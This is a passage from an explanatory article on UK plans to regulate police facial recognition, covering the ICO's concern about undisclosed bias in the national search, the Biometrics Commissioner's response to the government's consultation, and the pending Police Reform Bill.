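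The ICO said it was disappointing that nobody had told it earlier about the bias in the national search, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. A legal duty to report test results and wrongful arrests would leave the new body less reliant on what forces choose to tell it.

The new body may absorb the role of William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who supports the plans. In *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation*, Webster (2026) had asked for an independent regulator with statutory powers and serious sanctions. In the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), published on 17 November, he welcomed the promise of compliance powers but said the government's reply "lacks detail in a number of key areas". He asked which safeguards Parliament would put in the Act and which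 it would leave to the code, how anyone would measure necessity and proportionality, and whether the watchdog would have enough money and expertise.

None of this is law yet. The government intends to put the framework in its Police Reform Bill, which it had not laid before Parliament when Webster wrote. Drafting the code will take longer, because ministers have promised to consult the new regulator on it and the regulator does not exist yet. Forces may therefore be using the new algorithm well before they have new rules on handling its matches.
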